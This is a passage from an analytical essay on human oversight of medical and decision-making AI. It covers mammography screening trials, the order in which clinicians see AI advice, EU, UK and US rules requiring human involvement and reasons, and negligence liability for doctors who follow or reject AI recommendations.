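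The number of disagreements also depends on how suspicious an image has to look before the AI flags it. A hospital has to revisit this threshold after first setting it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed adjusting.

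### PRAIM: AI as a safety net

The German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use software with AI support. The AI labelled 57% of examinations "normal" in advance. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject the alert.

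After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), but the difference could be due to chance. The adjustment is important because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations it had labelled normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and tested the correction in several ways, but MASAI's random assignment gives more reliable evidence that AI caused the improvement.

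Two people still read every mammogram, so any savings were in reading time. Radiologists using the AI software took a median of 16 seconds over examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds over those with no label. Eisemann and colleagues also calculate that workload would fall by 57% if nobody read the examinations labelled normal.

The safety net displayed its alert in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim seems too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

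In PRAIM, a radiologist could reject an AI alert on her own authority. A second radiologist also read every mammogram, but could see the AI's result only by using the same software. In 59% of the examinations in the AI group, only one of the two used it. A case went to a consensus conference only if at least one of them found it suspicious. PRAIM therefore did not follow the rule of disagreement, because the second radiologist might not know that the first had disagreed with the AI. Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether the rejections were correct, and they do not mention any requirement to justify them.

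All three Swedish and German studies found more cancers without a clear rise in recalls, and radiologists always made the final decision about whom to recall. But the studies are too different to average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined two of them, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, with a Korean study, then advised against using the result because the studies addressed different questions.

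### Who goes first, and where the second opinion comes from

A radiologist can form her own view of a mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, as in MASAI, or after. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order of opinions with 70 clinicians and a language model adapted for diagnosis. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Some clinicians received the model's opinion before giving their own, some received it afterwards, and others used only conventional resources.

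Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it, according to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues. With so few clinicians, the difference of three percentage points between the two orders is too small to show that either is better. The figures measure accuracy, not whether a clinician who changed her diagnosis after consulting the AI could have defended the new one to a patient.

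In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The experiment measured accuracy, reliance on the AI, time and confidence, but not the quality of the radiologists' reasons.

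Kempt and Nagel's rule also has the physician answer first. If physicians behave like these veterinary radiologists, answering first will make them less inclined to consult anyone. This is a good reason to make the consultation compulsory, as Kempt and Nagel do, although a study of 19 veterinary radiologists can't establish how physicians will behave.

In experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people made decisions with an AI recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion from a peer or another AI model. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its correct ones, whether the opinion came from a peer or a model. When people could choose whether to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes avoided wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. Lu and colleagues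 measured reliance and accuracy but did not measure people's reasons for their decisions.

This result gives little support for preferring a human second opinion as a way to make people's decisions more accurate, so the main reason to prefer one has to be answerability.

AI can also reduce the number of human second opinions. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making in the treatment* of wrist injuries, doctors with an AI tool made a diagnosis without a CT scan or a senior colleague in 75% of cases, compared with 52% for doctors without it. They consulted a senior doctor in 11% of cases, compared with 21% for the others, though this difference on its own could be due to chance. The doctors with AI were no less accurate, so their patients may have been no worse off medically. But there were probably fewer cases in which a second person could explain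 the diagnosis.

### Whether AI gives an opinion at all

ScreenTrustCAD counted the AI as a reader alongside the radiologists. Clinicians and patients often don't see AI that way. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for or diagnose melanoma, most of whom had used AI tools. Experienced clinicians generally relied on their own judgement and used AI to reassure themselves about decisions they had already made. They described it as a "checker" or "validator", and regarded it as a real second opinion only in the few cases where they remained unsure. One dermatologist called it "just another tool", though one that is harder to interpret.

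The clinicians also said that inexperienced colleagues have the most to gain from treating AI as an expert guide but are the least able to notice when it is wrong. More experienced clinicians can notice its errors but may not let it influence them. If they consult it only for reassurance, they may not reconsider when it disagrees.

Patients disagree too. The heart patient who called AI output "just data" was in effect treating it like a blood test, which can make a physician reconsider but isn't usually called a second opinion. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports how 24 patients, including this one, responded to four scenarios in which AI had a growing role in deciding who should get an implanted defibrillator. All the patients rejected the last scenario, in which there was no longer a doctor in the consulting room, and insisted that a person remain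 responsible for the final decision. They expected doctors to judge whether the AI's recommendation suited the individual patient. The patients had volunteered through heart charities and patient associations, so others may feel differently.

Calling AI a second opinion matters if it affects what a hospital provides. A hospital that does so can tell patients that two readers have checked each scan, although only the human reader can answer a question about it. If patients have a right to a second opinion, they should know whether it comes from a person or an AI.

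### Reasons after a disputed reading

Suppose one of the 1,811 women in Stockholm whom only the AI flagged, and whom the radiologists did not recall, later learns that she has breast cancer and asks why nobody called her back. The hospital can tell her that the AI flagged her mammogram and that two radiologists decided against a recall. They may have had a good reason, such as a harmless cyst that had not changed for years. But unless someone wrote it down, they are unlikely to remember it after reading thousands of other mammograms. They could reread the image and explain what they see now, but by then they would know that she had cancer.

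A consensus discussion is the part of screening that most resembles the exchange of reasons Kempt and Nagel have in mind. The published results of the three studies give the outcomes of these discussions but not their content, so we can't tell whether the radiologists gave reasons for rejecting the AI's assessment or simply outvoted it.

The contrast between accuracy and answerability is greatest when AI reads mammograms alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI's flags led to 246 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 from two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. These figures make a strong case for letting the AI do the first reading alone. But no physician would then look at most of the mammograms, and Dembrower and colleagues recognise that this raises questions about medical responsibility. If the AI missed a woman's cancer, the hospital could cite the AI's track record, but nobody could tell her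 why her mammogram had seemed normal.

Researchers can assess doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. In their trial of a language model, Goh and colleagues had experts grade the findings that physicians gave for and against each possible diagnosis. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a small study in which trainee doctors' accuracy and the judged quality of their reasoning improved when they could see a strong model's list of possible diagnoses. A good written answer is not enough to show that a doctor can answer for her decision, because she might have taken it from the model and nobody had challenged her to defend it.

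A screening programme could test this more directly. It could take a sample of mammograms on which a radiologist and the AI disagree, and ask whoever makes the final decision to write down a reason before anyone knows the outcome. Another radiologist could then raise an objection, sometimes sound and sometimes not, and independent experts could judge the reply. The programme could compare decisions made by one radiologist with those made in a consensus discussion, to see whether the second person leads to better reasons as well as more detected cancers.

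## Legal duties to involve a person and give reasons

For some decisions, the law requires an organisation to involve a person or to explain the outcome to whoever it affects, whether or not the decision harms anyone. These duties differ from practices an organisation adopts voluntarily, such as a hospital asking its radiologists to record why they dismissed an AI system's warning. Some rules require only that a person be present, while others require that the person have the power to change the outcome, that they be competent to judge it, or that someone give reasons for it.

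### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. She must then be able to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

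The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A bank could let software make all its lending decisions and pay an employee to approve them.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

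The CJEU rejected that division of labour. It held that a "decision" can include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA produced the result automatically. The result also affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is already an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

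The court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted whether German law provided one.

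### The person who signs off

After SCHUFA, a credit score still falls under Article 22 when a bank employee formally makes each decision, if she nearly always follows the score. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about what the banks did. If they had often lent to people with low scores, the same score might not have counted as a decision.

A high rate of agreement with a score is weak evidence that someone is following it. Two careful radiologists agree about nearly every mammogram without deferring to each other, because nearly every mammogram is normal. Cases in which the person has evidence against the score are more revealing. Suppose a bank employee sees proof that an unpaid debt on an applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. If she refuses the loan anyway, or has no authority to do otherwise, the score has determined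 the outcome.

SCHUFA concerned the score and left open how much a person must do before the bank's own decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding law, but the CJEU has relied on them to interpret the GDPR.

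If physicians in Dr Parker's hospital followed PE-TER's recommendation in almost every case, a patient might argue that the recommendation was a decision too. The argument would face a difficulty, because in SCHUFA one company calculated the score and another used it, and much of the court's reasoning depended on that separation. A hospital that runs PE-TER itself can't send the patient to someone else for an explanation. If the argument succeeded, Article 22 would apply, and it allows automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital's best defence would be evidence that its physicians examine their patients and sometimes prescribe something else.

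### What counts as an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

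An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the system used in the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell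 a person the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the agency tells CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for five, she can point out the mistake. The court wanted this because it saw the explanation mainly as a way to exercise the right to contest the decision. But she still doesn't know why three years at one address should make a person more likely to pay €10 a month. The agency can therefore follow the court's suggestion without justifying its use of the factor.

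The words "actually applied" matter for language models because the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. An organisation that passed those reasons on to the applicant might give her a readable explanation of a procedure that was not used.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

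Data protection authorities can investigate and fine organisations that break these rules, and the people affected can go to court, where they may also claim compensation.

The GDPR, however, guarantees an explanation only when a decision is solely automated. If a bank employee really weighs an applicant's credit score against other evidence, the decision no longer counts as solely automated, and the applicant's right to an explanation becomes much less certain. The SCHUFA ruling helps the applicant only where the score still largely determines the result. An organisation that involves a competent person may therefore owe less explanation than one that involves nobody, even though that person could probably give better reasons.

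Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), member states seemed to have dropped this change from an early draft of their compromise. They have since agreed a negotiating position, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Until a new law passes, the existing article and the two judgments apply.

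### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person takes part, and its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, for example in hiring, credit assessment or the courts. Others are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, that already need safety checks under laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

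Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

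Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight appear here in some form. The override and the stop button give an overseer causal power, and understanding the system gives her part of the epistemic access she needs. The warning about automation bias concerns her self-control, but people who know about a bias may still not resist it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still accepted many planted errors.

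The articles place these duties on companies and other organisations, not on the overseer personally. They also do not require her to record why she accepted or rejected an output. A hospital could comply by training Dr Parker, giving her authority over PE-TER and making sure the override works, without asking for her reasons.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes draft Commission guidelines under which putting a person between a system and its effects does not take the system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. This matches the GDPR guidelines on token gestures. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also points out that enforcement is difficult because an authority can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily see whether the overseer would notice an error.

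National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check whether products comply with EU law, will enforce Articles 14 and 26. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. For example, if a stadium camera matches a visitor to a photograph of a banned fan, one steward's agreement with the match is not enough to have the visitor removed.

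This is a legal requirement for a second human opinion. Unlike Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, it applies even when the first person agrees with the AI, so it offers some protection against false confirmation. It doesn't require anyone to check the faces that the system failed to match, which makes sense if the main danger is that an innocent person will be stopped or searched.

The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because a strong resemblance misleads them both. The requirement to work "separately" should help, because it prevents the second person from simply endorsing the first person's conclusion, but the same poor photograph can still mislead them both.

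The two verifiers don't have to exchange reasons. A recital in the Act, which explains how to read the rule, suggests it may be enough for the system's logs to record both confirmations automatically. A large exception also allows EU or national law to waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two verifiers disproportionate. A mistaken identity can do great harm in those areas.

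### Explaining a decision that a person made

Article 86 addresses the odd limit in the GDPR by covering decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person was involved. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

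A job applicant could thus ask an employer how a ranking system influenced its choice and what other factors mattered. An employer who replied only that "a manager made the final decision" would not have answered either question. The organisation owes the explanation, so the manager need not answer in person, but someone will have to find out what she did with the ranking. Organisations that want to be able to answer such requests therefore have a good reason to make their reviewers keep notes.

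Patients may benefit less from Article 86 than job applicants. It applies to most of the uses in Annex III but not to systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product. PE-TER would probably be high-risk only as a medical device, so the patient with the lung clot could not rely on Article 86 to learn how PE-TER affected the prescription. Annex III does include some medical uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Dr Parker would still have her ordinary duty to inform her patient about a treatment.

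### Which duties apply now

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The AI Act's duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Bauer, they now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 follow this timetable. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it among the provisions for which lawmakers agreed new dates.

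It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, and its original starting date was also 2 August 2026. But it applies only when a system is high-risk, and it would be strange if people could enforce it before the rest of the high-risk rules took effect. Anyone who wants an explanation today should rely on the GDPR where possible.

The AI Act's oversight duties would probably not apply to PE-TER until August 2028. If a hospital installs it before then, its obligations come from medical law and data protection law.

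### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

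The Act does not define "meaningful". An employee who approves 300 refusals in an hour without opening a file would surely fail the test, and one who reads each file and sometimes disagrees with the score would pass. An employee who reads each file but has never disagreed is harder to classify. The government can specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

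Failing the test does not usually make a decision unlawful. The UK now allows most significant automated decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An organisation can therefore either involve someone properly from the start or offer human intervention afterwards to those who ask. The second option costs less if few people ask. People who don't realise their decision was automated are unlikely to ask, so the duty to tell them is important.

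The UK test depends on what the human decision-maker contributed, whereas in SCHUFA the CJEU considered what role the score played in the bank's decision and treated the score itself as the decision. Both approaches might well lead to the same result in OQ's case, but the explanation could come from a different company under each. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, enforces the new rules, and individuals can also go to court.

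### A judge's reasons in Wisconsin

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known judgment on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

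Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company treated its method as a trade secret and he could not challenge how the tool weighed the factors. The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records the tool had used, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

But the court set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Reports that include the scores must warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that it relies on data about groups and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The judge must also state which factors other than the score independently support the sentence.

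That last requirement makes *Loomis* almost the reverse of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which the Austrian credit agency must explain how it produced its result but need not persuade anyone that the result was right. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin judge has to justify the sentence on the basis of the case, without having to explain the score or even know how the tool calculated it.

The judge is therefore answerable for the sentence, and a defendant can enforce this by appealing. But once a high score has made a long sentence seem right, a judge can easily justify it by citing the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the offence. An appeal court that reads these reasons can't tell whether the judge would have chosen the same sentence without the score. It would have better evidence if judges wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, though *Loomis* does not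 require this.

### Two California laws

California has a more demanding rule for health insurers. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

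A dermatologist who signed off a refusal of heart surgery without the expertise to assess it would not meet this standard, and neither would a cardiologist who saw only the software's conclusion. California law also requires insurers to give clinical reasons for a refusal and to tell the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that person and dispute the refusal, which is close to the exchange of reasons that answerability requires. State insurance regulators enforce the rules, and patients can ask for an independent medical review.

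An insurer may still let software approve care without a physician, which seems sensible because a patient has little reason to contest an approval. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for each review, so a qualified physician under pressure could read each file too quickly to do more than agree with the software.

In September 2026 California also adopted a law against AI-only firing decisions. Such a ban requires a person to take part, but it does not by itself settle how much she has to do. A manager who reads a productivity score and presses "confirm" has taken part in some sense. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, specified what the person had to do. When an employer relied mainly on an automated system to dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file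 or a supervisor's evaluation.

### What the rules demand of the reviewer

| Rule | Presence | Power to change the outcome | Competence | Reasons | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 with the right of access | On request, after a permitted automated decision | Required by the guidelines | Required by the guidelines | How the system reached its result | Data protection authorities; the affected person |
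| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people | Yes | Yes | No | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Market surveillance authorities, including after a complaint |
| UK test | On request, if no one was meaningfully involved | Not defined | Not defined | Information about the decision | Information Commissioner's Office; the affected person |
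| *Loomis* | A judge | Yes | Warnings about the tool | Grounds independent of the score | The defendant, on appeal |
| California, medical necessity | Yes, for refusals, delays and changes | Yes | Yes, in the clinical issue | Clinical reasons | State regulators; the patient, through independent review |

Only the California insurance rule requires all four, and it can do so partly because it covers one kind of decision by one kind of professional. The AI Act has to cover recruiters, teachers and border guards, so its competence requirements are bound to be vaguer.

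None of the rules in the table expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A competent reviewer with full authority could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 and still perform no better than most of the bail judges. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively", and an authority could read this as a reason to ask for test results, for instance from a set of cases with known errors. Providers and hospitals have until the new deadlines to collect these results.

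## Who is liable after harm

Few patients' lawsuits over medical AI have led to a judge's written opinion, and Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, describes the case law as sparse. Lawyers therefore mostly predict what courts will do from older cases about doctors, drugs and devices. A patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove negligence, while one who sues a product's maker has to show that the product was defective.

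### Negligence step by step

Suppose Dr Parker follows PE-TER's recommendation, prescribes the full dose, and the patient suffers a major bleed. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove four things:

- Duty: Dr Parker owed the patient a duty of care. Nobody would dispute this, because she was treating the patient.
- Breach: she took less care than the law requires of a doctor in her position.
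- Causation: her breach led to the injury. If the patient would have bled just as badly on a smaller dose, the claim fails here.
- Damage: the patient suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation. A careless prescription that does no harm gives the patient no claim.

The patient has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

English courts judge breach of duty by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. In that case, a hospital had given a man electro-convulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, so the defendants won under this test.

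*Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997) concerned a child who died after doctors failed to insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords added that the supporting expert opinion must have a logical basis, which requires the experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits. The defendant still won, because the decision not to insert the tube was a reasonable professional judgement.

Guidelines leave the treatment of a small clot to the physician, so Dr Parker could probably find respectable experts to defend either the full dose or monitoring. *Bolitho* would matter if those experts said only that everyone at the hospital follows PE-TER. A court could then ask whether it is logical to follow PE-TER for a patient with past bleeding without considering whether the system works for such patients.

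A doctor can also be negligent by failing to tell a patient about a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider significant. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz argues that such risks may include an AI system's known tendency to do worse for patients like the one being treated. She thinks the doctor may have no duty to warn the patient if nobody has tested the system on such patients or found that it does worse for them.

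### Eight combinations of advice and decision

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers how US malpractice law would treat a doctor who follows or rejects an AI system's advice. In its example, a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, and its advice may be right or wrong for her. The table assumes that the wrong dose harms her and the right one doesn't.

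| Dose the AI recommends | AI's advice | Doctor | Patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Standard | Right | Rejects | Suffers harm | Likely |
| Standard | Wrong | Follows | Suffers harm | Unlikely |
| Standard | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Unusual | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Unusual | Right | Rejects | Suffers harm | Unlikely |
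| Unusual | Wrong | Follows | Suffers harm | Likely |
| Unusual | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |

In four of the eight combinations there is no harm, so there is no claim. In the other four, liability depends on whether the doctor gave the standard treatment, and the quality of the AI's advice makes no difference. A doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice will probably not be liable, even though following it would have prevented the harm.

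This gives doctors a reason to ignore the AI whenever it recommends something new. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the legally "safest" way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it only that way loses the benefit of any advice that is better than standard care.

The standard of care can change. Price and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, predicted that doctors would be able to cite unusual AI advice as a defence for following it well before they became liable for rejecting it. Many US states protect a doctor who does what a respectable minority of the profession does. Once enough good doctors follow a system's advice, this rule protects others who do the same, but it still protects those who keep to the older practice.

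The table works only if it is clear which treatment is standard. In the lung-clot case, the full dose, a short course and monitoring may all be acceptable, so Dr Parker would probably not be liable for any of them if she chose carefully. A patient who suffers serious harm may then receive no compensation from her, whatever PE-TER recommended.

### When the system is better than most doctors

Berz asks whether English law should hold a doctor negligent for rejecting the advice of a system that is more accurate than the average doctor. She concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow such a system at present, partly because it may be no better than the particular doctor, and partly because the patient may differ from those in its data. A claimant would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient.

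She thinks a duty could arise if regulators have approved the system and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the English health service, has endorsed it. Doctors would also have to know the system's limits before using it and be able to understand in clinical terms why it made a particular recommendation. General unease about AI would then not be enough to justify rejecting its advice. The doctor would need a good explanation, for example that the patient fell outside the group for which the developers designed the system.

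If courts adopt this view, the situation in the sixth row of the table becomes less safe for doctors, because following standard care may no longer be a complete defence. The situation in the seventh becomes safer, since relying on an endorsed system is at first sight reasonable. But Berz lists exceptions. A doctor may be negligent if she uses a system for a purpose it wasn't meant for, or relies on it when other clinical evidence contradicts it. If the possible harm is grave and the system's output comes with no intelligible reason, she may have to check it by conventional methods.

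The most doubtful of these conditions is that doctors understand the output. A doctor who ignored an alarming result from a reliable blood test could not excuse herself by saying she didn't understand the chemistry. Berz can fairly reply that it would be odd to require doctors to obey a recommendation that nobody can question. But the law might still require a doctor who receives an opaque warning from a reliable system to repeat a scan or call a colleague, even if it could not require her to adopt the system's diagnosis.

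Even where a doctor should have used a better system, the patient may be unable to prove causation. Suppose doctors miss 15% of a certain kind of tumour without AI and would miss 10% with it. If the AI causes no new misses, it would prevent 5 of every 15 misses. A patient whose tumour was missed without AI therefore has only a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the lack of it, which is less than the law requires. On such figures alone, a patient could succeed only if working without the AI more than doubled the risk of a miss. An English court considered this "doubling of the risk" test in *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd*, a case about contraceptive pills. Berz notes, however, that judges are reluctant to treat statistics about groups as proof of what happened to one person.

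### Overrides and second opinions as evidence

An override can make causation easier to prove. If a radiologist working without AI misses a tumour, the patient has to prove that someone could have seen it. If an AI tool marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the mark is evidence that the tumour was detectable at the time. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it and the lump is cancer, the patient can accuse her of ignoring a warning.

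The same override can be evidence of care, because it shows that she didn't simply accept the tool's result. It is better evidence if she recorded her reasons, for example that the lump had the typical features of a cyst and that the tool often raised false alarms about such cysts. Without that record, the court may have only a log entry that reads "suspicious: dismissed".

A missing record may count against the hospital. Berz discusses *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which an employer had failed to take noise measurements that the law required. The court judged the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no adverse conclusion from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz expects courts to apply these principles to AI, so that a hospital can't benefit from gaps it created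 in the evidence. She recommends that doctors record each output and why they accepted, modified or rejected it.

Once its delayed duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Patients often sue much later than that, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months might comply with the Act but be unable to show what PE-TER recommended or why Dr Parker disagreed.

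A second opinion can also help or hurt Dr Parker's defence. If a colleague examined the patient and agreed with Dr Parker, that is evidence that a competent doctor could reach the same conclusion. It isn't conclusive under *Bolam*, since two colleagues may share a bad habit that no responsible body of opinion would defend. If the colleague agreed with PE-TER and Dr Parker still rejected its advice, the patient's lawyer can point to two warnings instead of one.

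A hospital policy on second opinions can create liability as well as prevent it. English courts expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why. If a hospital adopted Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement and Dr Parker didn't call anyone for a second opinion, the patient could use the hospital's own rule as evidence of breach. The hospital should therefore write any exception for emergencies into the rule.

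Berz suggests that in areas such as cancer and emergency care, cases where a doctor disagrees with the AI system could automatically go to human review, particularly when the system reports low confidence or high risk. Hospitals might also set up standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists, modelled on existing arrangements for disputes about a patient's best interests. A panel could examine repeated disagreements over patients with past bleeding and advise doctors on future cases, but it would meet too late to help Dr Parker with a patient who needs treatment within the hour.

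### How mock jurors judge doctors

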